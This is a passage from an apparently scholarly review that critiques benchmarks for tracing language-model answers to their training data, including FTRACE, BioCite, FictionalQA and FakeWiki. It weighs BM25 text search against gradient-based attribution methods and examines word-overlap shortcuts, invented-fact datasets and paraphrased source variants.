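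Something similar holds for TracIn, for a less obvious reason. A token's row in the lookup table can affect the loss on a text only if the token occurs in that text. Every other row has a gradient of zero. When TracIn multiplies the gradient for a document $d$ by the gradient for a response $r$, only shared tokens contribute:

$$\nabla_E L(d)\cdot\nabla_E L(r)=\sum_{t\in d\cap r} g_t(d)\cdot g_t(r)$$

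Here $E$ is the lookup table and $g_t(d)$ is the gradient of the loss on $d$ for the row of token $t$. For the response, "text" includes the question. The formula applies to models like mT5 that use a separate table to choose their output. A document that shares no words with the query gets a score near zero, even if the model learned the fact from it. Only tokens that every example contains, such as the marker for the blank, still contribute to its score.

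This still does more than count shared words. Akyürek and colleagues point out that the gradient passes back through all the later layers before it reaches the table, so it carries some information about context. A shared word has more weight if it mattered to both predictions. But only shared words can contribute, which would explain why TracIn's results for Kenneth Leighton were full of other Leightons and Kenneths.

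At their best settings, the neural methods tested on FTRACE-TREx were largely matching words, which BM25 does very well. The benchmark therefore did not really compare word matching with methods that use a model's knowledge.

### The same test on newer models

mT5-base was a small model even in 2022, so the result might have been peculiar to it. In 2025 Jiao and colleagues reran a version of the test on three newer models. They used 285 facts with ten supporting examples each and added 5,000 irrelevant examples, for a training set of 6,708. Because these models predict the next word instead of filling in blanks, each prompt began with an instruction to complete the sentence. The table gives Recall@50, the share of the supporting examples that appeared in the top 50.

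| Target model | BM25 | Hidden states | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 0.780 | 0.120 | 0.226 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.858 | 0.450 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.866 | 0.370 | 0.257 |

BM25's lead is far larger here than in the original test. Its scores differ between models even though it uses no information from them. This is probably because Jiao and colleagues kept only facts that a given model handled consistently over five runs, so each model has a different set of queries.

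Jiao and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' low scores to the benchmark, whose supporting examples resemble the queries so closely in wording and structure that a simple search finds them. The format, which repeats an instruction in every document, may also have hurt the gradient methods. BM25 gives almost no weight to words that occur in every document, so the instruction could not distort its results. The standard gradient methods have no such correction, and some of the similarity they detected may have come from the instruction. The low scores do not mean that these methods found nothing relevant to the models' behavior, since deleting the examples they selected and retraining changed the models more than deleting BM25's selections did.

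Invented facts do not solve the problem, because an invented name is even rarer than a real one. Yu and colleagues taught a model with 4 billion weights a set of made-up functions, each with a new name and a fixed return value. Their test questions used a format that appears in none of the training documents. BM25 still found every supporting document, for a recall of 1.00, because the function's name identified them. The best gradient method in its standard form reached 0.76.

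Yu and colleagues then added one distractor for each supporting document. The distractors copied the format of the questions but described functions that no question asked about. BM25 fell only to 0.96, while no standard gradient method got above 0.15. BM25's score is weak evidence that it can resist distractors designed to catch word matching, because these distractors share only the common words of the question and lack the rare name, which carries most of the weight in BM25.

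Three gradient methods did as well as BM25, reaching 0.99 or 1.00 with the distractors present, after Yu and colleagues changed how they scored gradients. They corrected for saturation, the shrinking of gradients on tokens that the model already predicts confidently, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. So a method that uses the model's gradients and one that looks up a name can both get nearly perfect scores on this test. Yu and colleagues list this as one of the test's limitations and call for datasets in which text overlap is not a reliable shortcut.

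### Splitting the questions by overlap

A single average can hide how much a method depends on shared words. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated easy cases from hard ones in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, which examines AI systems that write literature reviews with citations. When a citation fails a check, their software looks for a better passage among those the system had retrieved. This tests only support, since the candidate passages are available when the system writes its answer and the test doesn't measure what the model learned in training.

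They measured this step on 1,375 questions about research papers for which people had marked the supporting passage. A method succeeded if it ranked that passage first, which random guessing would do about 3 percent of the time. They compared BM25 with Gemma-4-26B, an open language model from Google, and computed the word overlap between the answer and the marked passage for each question.

| Questions | Number | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B |
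|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-overlap half | 687 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Lower-overlap half | 688 | 0.494 | 0.635 |
| Lowest-overlap quarter | 344 | 0.299 | 0.529 |
| All | 1,375 | 0.690 | 0.761 |

BM25, a decades-old formula, and Gemma, a modern language model, did equally well when the answer and the passage shared many words. Gemma was clearly better when they shared few, and it succeeded almost twice as often in the quarter of questions with the least overlap. Reading ability therefore makes a difference on only some of the questions. If a benchmark took nine tenths of its questions from the higher-overlap half and one tenth from the lower, BM25 would score about 0.847 and Gemma about 0.861, which most readers would consider a tie.

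Low overlap also made the task harder for Gemma, so it doesn't perfectly isolate understanding. Two Qwen models in the same comparison scored 0.51 and 0.52 over all the questions, well below BM25, so a language model isn't automatically the better choice. Even Gemma missed 80 passages that BM25 ranked first, though BM25 missed 177 that Gemma ranked first. Still, splitting the results by overlap takes little compute and would have made FTRACE-TREx much easier to interpret.

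### What a win for text search proves

Jiao and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks reward overlap "rather than truly evaluating factual attribution." The reasoning behind this conclusion goes roughly as follows:

1. BM25 never examines the model that gave the answer.
2. The documents that influenced an answer depend on the model, since two models can learn the same fact from different documents.
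3. So BM25 does not detect influence. If it scores well, the benchmark's correct documents must also tend to be the ones that share words with the query.
4. If a method can pass the test without detecting influence, then passing the test is not evidence that any other method detects it.

The argument is sound but limited, because BM25 may predict influence well without detecting it. If a model learns nearly everything about the Quennard Lamp from documents that name the lamp, a search for the name will usually find the documents responsible. The connection between shared words and influence could therefore come from how models learn rather than from a quirk of the benchmark. Testing this requires cases where documents with many shared words have little influence, or documents with few shared words have a lot.

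A low score might be informative even if a high one is not. Akyürek and colleagues take a similar view. They present BM25 mainly as a reference point and argue that methods meant to trace a prediction back to the training data should be able to find the sentences that taught a fact. This argument is strong only if the sentences labeled as stating a fact are always the ones that taught it, and Chang and colleagues later found that such sentences had less effect on their model than the passages TrackStar had chosen. A method could therefore lose points on FTRACE-TREx for ranking influential text highly when that text does not state the fact.

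A more direct check is to run an attribution method on a copy of the model that has not been trained on the candidate documents. A method that detects influence should then do much worse, while BM25's ranking would stay the same. The "before" column of the FTRACE-TREx results comes close to this check, since those copies had not yet been fine-tuned on the TREx examples and could not yet produce the answers. TracIn scored 62.38 before fine-tuning and 48.56 after, which surprised Akyürek and colleagues. The check is imperfect because pretraining had included Wikipedia, so the copies may have seen some of the same sentences. Even so, the higher score before fine-tuning makes it unlikely that TracIn's score on this benchmark mainly measured what fine-tuning had taught the model.

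FTRACE-TREx is best understood as a measure of how well a method finds sentences with a matching fact label. Its scores, high or low, provide little evidence about which method best detects influence.

### When support is what the user wants

Many people who ask for a source want a document that backs up the answer, and for them a text search such as BM25 may be the right tool. A fact-checker who wants to know whether any page in a collection says that the lamp burned rapeseed oil doesn't need gradients. BM25 also takes much less computation. Yu and colleagues report that one job computing three gradient methods for 5,000 documents took about 39 hours on a single graphics processor. They estimate about six seconds for BM25 on an ordinary processor.

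Goo and colleagues accept this reasoning and use BM25 as the default for finding a replacement passage. Gemma was more accurate, but BM25 doesn't require hosting a model and always gives the same result.

In their system, BM25 finds a candidate passage, but the citation changes only if a separate model, trained to judge support, confirms that the passage supports the claim. The second step is needed because shared words cannot distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it. On a set of scientific claims, the average word overlap was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. The model gave average probabilities of 0.83 for supporting passages and 0.50 for refuting ones.

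So the reply succeeds, but it changes what a good benchmark should contain. If support is the goal, BM25 is a legitimate competitor. The benchmark then needs many documents like the harbor history, which gives the answer in unfamiliar words, and like the biography, which repeats the name but doesn't give the answer. Without them, a method could score well just by finding the name. FakeWiki scores support and includes both kinds of document, so BM25 would be an obvious method to try on it. Li and colleagues didn't include BM25 among their eleven baselines, so we can't tell from their results how well the benchmark prevents this shortcut.

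## Invented facts and articles whose source is known

The correct sources in FTRACE-TREx were uncertain, because the target model had already been trained on Wikipedia and the fact labels may contain errors. Inventing the facts avoids both problems. If no real text mentions a Quennard Lamp, a model that can name the lamp's fuel must have learned it from text the researchers added to its training data, and they know which of their texts mention the fuel.

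Akyürek and colleagues call the general procedure novel fact injection. Researchers collect facts that the model does not know, write training examples that state them, and train the model until it can reproduce them. The examples written for a fact are then its correct sources.

### Conditions for a known source

This reasoning depends on four conditions:

- The fact is new, meaning that no text in the model's earlier training stated it.
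- The model cannot infer or guess the fact from other knowledge. A model that has never read about the Quennard Lamp might still say that it burned whale oil at first, because many lamps did.
- The model actually learned the fact from the inserted text.
- The inserted texts state the fact only where the researchers think they do.

The second and third conditions interact, because guessable questions do more harm when the model has learned fewer of the invented facts. Let $\ell$ be the share of the facts that the model learned and $g$ its chance of guessing right on the rest. Its accuracy is $a=\ell+(1-\ell)g$, and lucky guesses make up the share $(1-\ell)g/a$ of its correct answers. With $g=0.1$, this share is about 1 percent if the model learned 90 percent of the facts, and about 19 percent if it learned only 30 percent.

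### Facts drawn at random

The safest way to make a fact unguessable is to draw it at random. Akyürek and colleagues did this in FTRACE-Synth, the synthetic half of their benchmark. It has 5,000 entities, each identified only by a number, and 37 relations taken from their collection of real facts, such as "was born in" and "is owned by." They paired entities at random to produce 50,000 facts for training. One test question is "entity-3300 was written in ___," and the answer is "entity-CMXCVII," or entity 997 in Roman numerals.

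The researchers gave every entity four written forms to reduce word overlap between questions and sources. Entity 4 can appear as "4-entity," "entity-4," "IV-entity" or "entity-IV." Each relation also has a paraphrase, so "was born in" alternates with "'s birth place is."

mT5 answered none of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 81 percent afterwards, counting any written form of the right entity as correct. This comparison is the most direct check in the literature that a model learned the facts it was tested on. As with the real facts, Akyürek and colleagues scored attribution only on answers the model had gained from fine-tuning.

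| Method | Mean reciprocal rank (×100) | Correct sources among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 87.69 | 52.02% |
| Hidden states | 99.58 | 97.12% |
| TracIn (gradients) | 100.00 | 99.50% |
| Any example with the same answer | 36.47 | 30.43% |

This order is the reverse of that for real facts. Akyürek and colleagues take this as evidence that attribution methods can have advantages over text search when novelty and word overlap are controlled. That seems reasonable, but the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

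One reason is that the methods again ranked a shortlist. It contained about 62 correct sources and at most 300 other examples, so a random order would give a mean reciprocal rank of about 36. The shortlist again favors every method except BM25.

The other reason is that BM25 split the text into words only at spaces, so it treated "entity-3300" and "3300-entity" as unrelated words. If each entity name in a source takes one of the four forms at random, the chance that at least one of the two names matches its spelling in the question and answer is $1-(3/4)^2$, or 44 percent. About 27 of the 62 sources would then share at least one name with the query, and only about four would share both. This fits BM25's results. It usually ranked a correct source first, but nearly half of its top ten were other examples, presumably ones that mention the same entity in a different fact.

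A search program that also split text at hyphens would find "3300" in two of the four forms. mT5 probably did something similar, because it breaks text into pieces smaller than these strings. Some of TracIn's lead may therefore come from this finer splitting rather than from anything the model learned. The Roman numerals are a better test, since no way of splitting "MMMCCC" produces "3300."

FTRACE-Synth meets the conditions for a known source about as well as any benchmark could, but its sentences are nothing like the text an auditor would search. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* comes a step closer to ordinary prose with BioCite, a collection of 100,000 short documents about invented people. The underlying biographies give six facts per person: date of birth, city of birth, field of study, university, employer, and city of work. Each fact is stated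 in a sentence that follows a fixed template and includes the person's full name.

Each BioCite document mixes facts about two to four people, and each fact occurs in only one document. For example, one document contains Marleigh Austin's employer and university, Isaiah Brown's field of study and birthday, and two facts each about Lora Johnston and Kyle Goodwin. A person's other facts are mostly in other documents. Searching for "Lora Johnston" therefore narrows the choice to several documents, but her name alone doesn't identify which one contains a particular fact.

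### Labels that give away the answer

The document labels that a model learns to cite in BioCite create a new version of the shortcut problem, because the model can produce a label without remembering the document if the label resembles the question too closely. But the model may not be able to learn a label that is unrelated to the document's content. Each label therefore combines the first three letters of each person's surname, in random order, so the label for the document above is "bro-goo-aus-joh." Several people share each surname, so a surname alone doesn't identify the document.

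They then tested whether the model was merely copying surnames. They took 352,000 pairs of questions about people with the same surname and compared the model's ten most probable labels for the two questions in each pair. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.08. They concluded that the model relies on the fact as well as on the name.

The test rules out a model that uses only the surname, but not one that uses the surname to narrow the search. An example in the paper suggests that narrowing happens. Two questions about people named West shared none of their three most probable labels, yet five of the six labels contained "wes."

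A comparison with random labels is more convincing. When each label was a string of eight random digits, the model's first choice of label was right for 39.8 percent of the questions it answered correctly, compared with 47.3 percent for surname labels. The model therefore keeps most of its ability to cite when the label contains no clue. The researchers explain the gap by saying that digits are harder to associate with facts than pieces of words are. That may be true, but the surname clue could also explain some of the gap.

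The experiment also measured how well the model, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights, learned the documents. The model first trained on all of them and then practiced answering questions about half. On questions about the other half, it got 80.9 percent exactly right when the training text had no labels, and 88.8 percent when a surname label followed every sentence. The citation scores exclude the questions the model got wrong.

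### Facts in realistic prose

Templates make the conditions easy to satisfy because a program chooses every fact. When a language model writes free prose, it also chooses the facts, and it chooses plausible ones. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) describes at length how much harder the conditions are to satisfy with free prose.

The researchers wanted documents that look like ordinary web pages but describe events that never happened. OpenAI's GPT-4o first wrote 100 short premises. Each prompt included a year and some random words to keep the premises varied. It also listed topics to avoid, such as time travel and space travel, because the researchers wanted events that could have happened on Earth. GPT-4o then expanded each premise into a structured list of people, places, dates and causes. It used each list to write 15 documents: five news articles, three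 social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. Each of the 1,500 documents has five questions, for a total of 7,500.

To remove guessable questions, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question once with the document and once without it. They kept only the questions it failed to answer without the document, and removed exact duplicates. This left 3,036 of the 7,500 questions. GPT-4o had been told to write questions that could not be answered from real-world knowledge, so instructions alone are evidently not enough to prevent guessable questions.

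Even the cleaned set has overlaps. Two of its questions ask where a "Ring of Silence Protocol" had its first pilot test and where someone first built a sound-absorbing moat. The answer to both is "Lake Ypsilon" because the questions come from documents about the same premise. The answers also include a Lila Sorvino, a Dr. Lila Harrington and a Lillian Abbott. Language models seem to reuse the same kinds of names, which makes it harder to confine an invented fact to one document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that their documents may overlap across events and styles more than they wanted.

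If a question comes from a corporate manual, but an encyclopedia entry about the same event also contains the answer, a method that finds the entry has found a correct source. A benchmark that accepts only the manual would score this as a failure.

### Checking that the model learned the fact

Comparing accuracy before and after training is enough for FTRACE-Synth, because a model has almost no chance of guessing one entity out of 5,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that this comparison can mislead for realistic prose. They trained Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on the documents about two thirds of their events and withheld everything about the rest. The training text was 5 percent invented documents and 95 percent ordinary web text. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions with four options.

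| Questions about | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 1,984 | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events withheld from training | 1,052 | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. The two gains differ by half a point, which could easily be chance with this many questions. Training on web text alone brought no such improvement, so the invented documents caused it. But the model mostly learned something general, perhaps what sort of answer such documents tend to contain. If an auditor looked for the source of a newly correct answer about a withheld event, they would find no training document that states the answer.

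Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were crude. A program had assembled the wrong options from the answers to other questions, so some were absurd and others nearly identical to the right answer. The phrase "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in almost a third of the questions, and the model often preferred it before training. Part of the gain came from the model losing this preference. Better questions might have revealed more learning of specific facts. Still, the result shows why a check on learning needs control questions about articles that the model has not seen.

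How well a model can recite its training text doesn't show how well it can answer questions about that text. In the same study, training on the structured lists of facts brought the loss on those lists close to zero, so the model could nearly reproduce them, but this training improved its answers the least. When invented text made up half or all of the training mixture, the models memorized it word for word and at no point got better at predicting related documents.

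Research on watermarks, hidden signals that let the owner of a text detect its use, offers a different kind of control. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a copyright holder add invented facts to a website, hidden from human visitors. A model that knows these facts has probably trained on the site. The main example is Heritage Pie, a dish from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. A language model invented the name and listed plausible countries and ingredients, and a random draw picked one from each list. Another model then wrote many different documents about the pie.

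To test for learning, they compare the true statement with 1,000 control statements that replace the true attributes with others from the same lists, such as France and turkey. They measure how unusual the model's loss on the true statement is:

$$z=\frac{L_{\text{true}}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the loss on the controls. A value below about $-1.7$ would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. The test is fair because the true combination is drawn at random, so before training the model should assign it no higher probability, on average, than the alternatives. A model might well predict that an Argentine pie contains beef, but it has no particular basis for predicting pheasant with okra.

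The experiments also suggest roughly how often a fact must be repeated. In a model with 160 million weights, trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, the test was significant for every document length only with 256 or more documents about the pie. With fewer documents, the results varied a lot between the pie and three other invented items. Cui and colleagues then continued the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion weights, on another 100 million tokens with 1,000 pie documents mixed in. The value of $z$ was $-5.4$, and still $-4.6$ after further training on ordinary trivia questions. When they asked this final model about the pie 100 times, it gave the right attribute in 76.5 percent of its answers on average.

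That is a strong sign of learning, but it took 1,000 documents to teach four attributes of one pie. Since all the documents state the same facts, the test shows that the model was trained on some of them, but not which ones. This may be enough for a copyright holder who inserted all of them.

### How FakeWiki was made

Li and colleagues wanted natural prose as in FictionalQA, together with a separate source for each answer. They built the benchmark in this order:

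1. Three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, wrote encyclopedia articles. The prompt asked for a realistic-sounding topic that does not exist, with invented technical, scientific, cultural or historical details that fit together. Topics include people, places, artifacts, events, organizations and technical concepts.
2. A program removed near-duplicates, using MinHash to find pairs of articles with an estimated Jaccard overlap of 0.85 or more.
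3. A language model received each remaining title and answered "Yes" if it named something real or "No" if it was made up. Li and colleagues discarded the articles whose titles it judged real. This left 3,537 articles.
4. A language model wrote five questions and short answers for each article, under instructions to rely only on facts in the article. That makes 17,685 questions.
5. Language models also produced rewritten versions that still count as sources, and edited distractors that do not.
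6. Li and colleagues continued the pretraining of the nine chat models on the resulting texts, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and without any of the questions or answers.
7. They put the questions to each trained model and recorded its responses for the attribution methods to trace.

Leaving the questions out of the training data matters because a model trained on the questions paired with their answers could repeat an answer without having learned anything from the article.

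Li and colleagues also divided the articles 80/20, or roughly 2,830 to 707. The division is for attribution methods that need training, in particular their own ranking model, which learns from responses matched with their sources. The target models trained on all the articles. The ranking model trains on responses about the larger group and is tested on responses about the smaller one, with the full corpus available to search. All versions of an article stay in the same group, so the ranking model can't succeed by memorizing which names go with which article. It can still learn patterns common to both groups, such as how these three generators phrase a fact and how the questions are worded. A good score on the smaller group therefore doesn't guarantee similar results on documents from elsewhere.

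### What the filters let through

The near-duplicate filter is quite permissive. At a Jaccard overlap of 0.85, two articles of equal length share about 92 percent of their short runs of words. The filter removes copies with a few changed words, but two articles about different inventions by the same fictional engineer would pass easily, even if both gave her birthplace. Such repetition is a realistic possibility, given the repeated names in FictionalQA. Using three generators should make it somewhat less likely, but Li and colleagues describe no search for facts that appear in more than one article.

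The existence filter has a larger gap because it checks only the title. "Quennard Lamp" would rightly pass, but suppose its article added that whale oil was a common lamp fuel in the early nineteenth century. This is true, and it could have been in the training data of any of the nine target models. If one of the five questions were about this fact, the benchmark would attribute a correct answer to the article even though the model could have given it without the article. The prompt for the articles forbids real topics but not real facts about the wider world, and the prompt for the questions requires only that the article contain the answer.

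A target model can also guess answers it never learned from the articles, because language models wrote them and chose details that another language model is likely to guess. Heritage Pie avoids this problem with its random draw, and FictionalQA reduces it by testing whether a model can answer without the document. Li and colleagues report neither safeguard. The simplest remedy would be to ask each target model the 17,685 questions before the continued pretraining and drop those it gets right. This would remove questions about real facts as well as easily guessed ones, whatever the title looks like.

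The filter may also make the shortcut from rare names worse. A question of at most 20 words usually has to name its topic to make sense, and an invented article's topic has an invented name. Names that sound like something real are more likely to fail the existence check, so those that pass are probably more distinctive and easy for BM25 to find. FTRACE-Synth avoids this weakness by varying the spelling of its names, and BioCite reduces it by scattering each person's facts, but an encyclopedia article normally keeps the name and the facts together. FakeWiki relies on rewritten sources, edited distractors and reworded questions to counteract this.

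### How much the target models learned

The most serious gap concerns the third condition. Li and colleagues do not report how accurately the target models answered the probe questions, either before or after the continued pretraining, so readers cannot tell whether a model learned 90 percent of the facts or 20 percent.

Results from the other datasets don't settle the question. The BioCite model and the smallest FakeWiki target are both versions of TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights, but the BioCite model was trained at four times the learning rate and made ten passes over its documents, which included copies with the sentences reordered. It was also trained to answer questions of the same form. Its facts were single short sentences, whereas a FakeWiki fact may be in the middle of a long one. FakeWiki's three passes over an article and a few rewritten versions also come to far fewer exposures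 than the 1,000 documents about one pie. The larger target models may well have needed fewer, and the rewritten versions should have helped, but this is a guess.

Two details of the training make the outcome harder to predict. Li and colleagues mention no ordinary web text in the mixture, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a mixture heavy in invented text led to word-for-word memorization. Li and colleagues also describe the training text as articles and "document variants," which may include the edited distractors. If so, the training text contained some articles both with a fact and with that fact missing or changed.

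The missing accuracy figure matters because when the model answers wrongly, the article counted as the correct source doesn't support its answer. Suppose a target model answers that the Quennard Lamp burned kerosene after 1893. The lamp article contradicts this, and possibly no article in the corpus supports it. The evaluation as described has no step that removes wrong answers, so a method would still get credit for ranking the lamp article in its top ten. For such a response, the test measures whether a method can find the article the question is about. The more often the model was wrong, the more the overall score measures this instead of whether the method finds articles that support the answer.

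It also complicates comparisons between target models. An attribution method could do better on one model than on another because the first model's hidden states contain clearer evidence of its sources, or because that model learned more of the facts and gave more informative answers. FTRACE and BioCite avoid this problem by scoring attribution only where the model answered correctly.

Li and colleagues could fill most of this gap without new training by grading the responses they already have and reporting the scores for correct answers separately. Showing that the target models learned those answers from the articles would take a little more work. It would require asking the original models the same questions and, given the FictionalQA result, using a set of articles that the target models never trained on. The 707 test articles can't serve as that set because the target models trained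 on them too.

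## Rewritten documents that still count as sources

A source-preserving variant is a rewritten document that still counts as a correct source in a benchmark. The harbor history in the BM25 example, which calls the lamp's fuel colza, could be one for the Quennard Lamp. A method that identifies sources by the facts they contain should still find the variant. If a method finds the original article but not the rewritten one, it probably relied on the original's wording.

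Li and colleagues added two kinds of source-preserving variant to FakeWiki, both of which count as correct sources. Paraphrases restate an article in other words. Retro-generated documents are written from the questions and answers, with the answers embedded in an article on an unrelated topic.

### Paraphrased articles

A language model paraphrased each article under an instruction to use different words and a different structure while "retaining all main ideas." The model did not see the five questions, which could be about any detail, not just the main ideas. A paraphrase saying that the harbor board "later changed fuels" would satisfy the instruction but omit the answer, and it would still count as a source. Li and colleagues describe no check for this. Such omissions are probably uncommon, since the articles are short and language models tend to keep most of what they paraphrase.

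Names matter more. The instruction doesn't ask the model to change them, and it could hardly do so, because an article about a lamp with a different name would no longer answer the question. A faithful paraphrase of the lamp article might read:

> Ostrevik's harbor once relied on a fog signal called the Quennard Lamp. Its designer, the glassmaker Ilse Tarrobane, surrounded the flame with green glass in 1874 to set it apart from the white lights on fishing vessels. The lamp burned whale oil until a shortage led the harbor board to switch to rapeseed oil in 1893. The tower fell in a storm in 1921, and the lens is now in the town's customs house.

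Nearly every sentence in the paraphrase differs from the original, but its BM25 score is almost the same. With the word weights from the earlier example, and assuming average length, the original article scores 26.9 for the question and answer about the fuel. The paraphrase scores 26.1, because the only scoring word it lacks is "after."

The scoring rule weakens the test further because any correct version in the top ten is enough, and the original article stays in the candidate corpus. A method that recognizes no paraphrases can therefore still get full marks by finding the originals. The variants make the task a little harder by taking up places in the top ten. If every article has one paraphrase, one retro-generated document and one edited distractor, versions of just three wrong articles can fill all ten places.

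Removing the original articles from the candidate corpus and scoring only the paraphrases would measure what the paraphrases are meant to test, without retraining the target models. Li and colleagues don't report results by type of variant, so evidence on rewording must come from other studies.

### Experiments with reworded queries

These studies reworded the query and left the training text unchanged. For BM25, this is nearly the same test as rewording the training text, because BM25 scores only the words that the query and the text share.

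In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) took 100 queries from FTRACE-TREx and built a corpus of 10,000 training examples that included all the correct sources. They ran BM25 on the original queries and then on paraphrases of them generated by an open-source program. Precision is the share of retrieved examples that are correct sources, and recall is the share of correct sources that BM25 retrieved.

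| Results counted | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Top 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Top 25 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

BM25 lost roughly a quarter of its precision, but its first result was still correct for 62 percent of the reworded queries. FTRACE-TREx queries are very short, like "Kenneth Leighton plays piano," so changing one or two words removes a large part of what BM25 can match. A FakeWiki question with its answer usually has more words to match.

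Chen and colleagues compared BM25 with their own method, which uses a language model to judge support. It first groups the training examples by similarity, and GPT-4 lists keywords for each group. For each query, the program picks the groups whose keywords resemble it, and GPT-4 marks each example in those groups as supporting the query or not. Precision was 0.81 and recall 0.69, and the paper reports the same figures after paraphrasing. This method also depends on names, since GPT-4 is prompted to focus on key entities when it chooses keywords. If the paraphrasing program had often changed the names, the method would have picked the wrong groups. The stable results suggest that the names mostly survived and that BM25 lost precision because other words changed.

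Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) tested rewording in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, using a method that examines the model's training. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. For training data, it credits each document with the average improvement it brings when added to subsets of the other documents. Computing this directly would require retraining the model an enormous number of times. Wang and colleagues instead divide the change in loss at each step of a single training run among the documents, then add up each document's shares. In its simplest form, their method is TracIn calculated at every training step instead of from a few saved copies of the model.

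They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a large text collection called the Pile. They picked a passage from the training data and had GPT-4 write versions that differed more and more from the original. They used each version as a query and measured the original passage's average rank among about 320,000 training texts, where 1 is the best rank.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with an 82-million-weight model, about 1,000 training texts, and DeepSeek as the paraphraser. Adam, the usual algorithm for updating a language model's weights, adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's past gradients. A plain product of two gradients can therefore misjudge how much a document changed the model, and their version of the method corrects for this.

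| Query | BM25, 320,000 texts | Data Shapley, 320,000 texts | BM25, 1,000 texts | Data Shapley for Adam, 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical to the passage | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| Significant paraphrase | 1.6 | 32 | 169.8 | 96.6 |
| Similar topic | 20,917 | 141.6 | 328.4 | 69.4 |

In the larger experiment, even a significant paraphrase barely affected BM25, which did much better than Data Shapley on these queries. In the smaller one, significant paraphrases had an average rank of 169.8 out of about 1,000, where guessing would give about 500. The two groups evidently used "significant" differently. The passage that Ding and colleagues print is a single sentence about Joseph Brooks loyalists seizing an arsenal in 1874, so it has few names that a paraphrase could remove. The average rank also doesn't show whether most of the rewrites did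 somewhat badly or a few did very badly.

The smaller experiment is weak evidence about gradient methods in general. Its standard influence function gave the original passage an average rank of 140.8 even when the query was partly identical to it, but in the larger experiment the influence function ranked the original first. The Adam version also did better on "similar topic" than on "significant paraphrase," the opposite of what would be expected from a method that tracks facts.

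BM25 fails in the "similar topic" row, but these queries don't preserve the source's content. In the example Wang and colleagues print, the training passage is about new members of a band called OAG, and the query is a story about a violinist who discovers jazz. No one could cite the passage for anything in the story. An average rank of about 142 among 320,000 texts may show that the passage helped the model with stories about musicians. Wang and colleagues argue that some data owners should therefore receive royalties even when the output does not resemble their work. The experiment doesn't establish how large the royalties should be, because it only ranks the texts, and on average about 140 others ranked higher. The test also concerns how well GPT-2 predicts a story written by GPT-4, not something GPT-2 produced.

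How much paraphrasing affects text search therefore depends on whether it keeps names, dates and other rare words. A benchmark could measure this by reporting the word overlap between each paraphrase and its original. FakeWiki's paraphrases are probably like the milder ones in these experiments, because an encyclopedia article about an invented thing has to keep naming it.

### Answers hidden in unrelated articles

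Retro-generated documents are FakeWiki's attempt to break the link between a fact and its usual topic. The language model that writes them receives the five questions and answers but not the original article. Its instructions are roughly these:

1. Invent a cover topic that has nothing to do with the questions. If they are about biology, for example, the article could be about architecture.
2. Write an article of at most 500 words on that topic, with a title.
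3. Work the meaning of each answer into the article exactly once. A synonym, a related term, a mild pun or a split across two clauses is allowed, but a simple search for the original wording should not find it.
4. Put the hidden material where readers pay little attention, such as a parenthesis, a footnote, a caption, a stray citation or the first letters of successive sentences.
5. Never mention the original question or reveal that the article hides anything, and add no other facts that answer the question.

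Suppose the questions about the Quennard Lamp include its fuel after 1893 (rapeseed oil), the color of its glass (green) and the year the tower fell (1921). The following made-up article hides these three answers as the instructions ask:

> The Marrowby Stitch is a way of binding books without glue. The binder folds each sheet twice and pulls a waxed thread through the crease (some workshops treat the thread with colza). Early covers were calfskin the color of moss. One bindery still teaches the stitch, and its pattern book dates from MCMXXI.

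FakeWiki would count this article as a correct source for all three answers, even though it never mentions the Quennard Lamp. A reader would learn from it that some bookbinders treat their thread with colza. That doesn't imply anything about a lamp, so the article fails all three tests of support that Worledge and colleagues describe, including the loosest. Training a model on the article wouldn't teach it which fuel the lamp burned either.

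The printed instructions do not rule out a better document. They require the article to include the meaning of each answer, but not to state what the answer is about. However, they describe the task as camouflaging "a factual statement," and they ban *other* facts that answer the question, which implies that the hidden material should answer it. A language model that read the instructions this way might add the footnote "Colza, the oil that the Quennard Lamp burned after 1893, keeps the thread supple," which is a genuine source. Real documents also contain facts unrelated to their main subject in footnotes and asides. An auditor who searches only documents on the expected topic would miss these facts, so a benchmark has good reason to include them.

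That is the best case for counting retro-generated documents, but the footnote contains the word "Quennard," which gives BM25 a rare name to match again. If the writer leaves the name out to prevent this, the document usually stops being a source. A description such as "the green fog light at Ostrevik" could replace the name, as long as another document in the corpus identifies the lamp that way. FTRACE-Synth's Roman numerals would look strange in an encyclopedia article.

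Li and colleagues do not report checking how many of FakeWiki's retro-generated documents link the answers to the right subject. They could give a judge each document with one question and ask whether the document alone answers it. With one such document per article, this would take 17,685 judgments, a manageable number for a language model.
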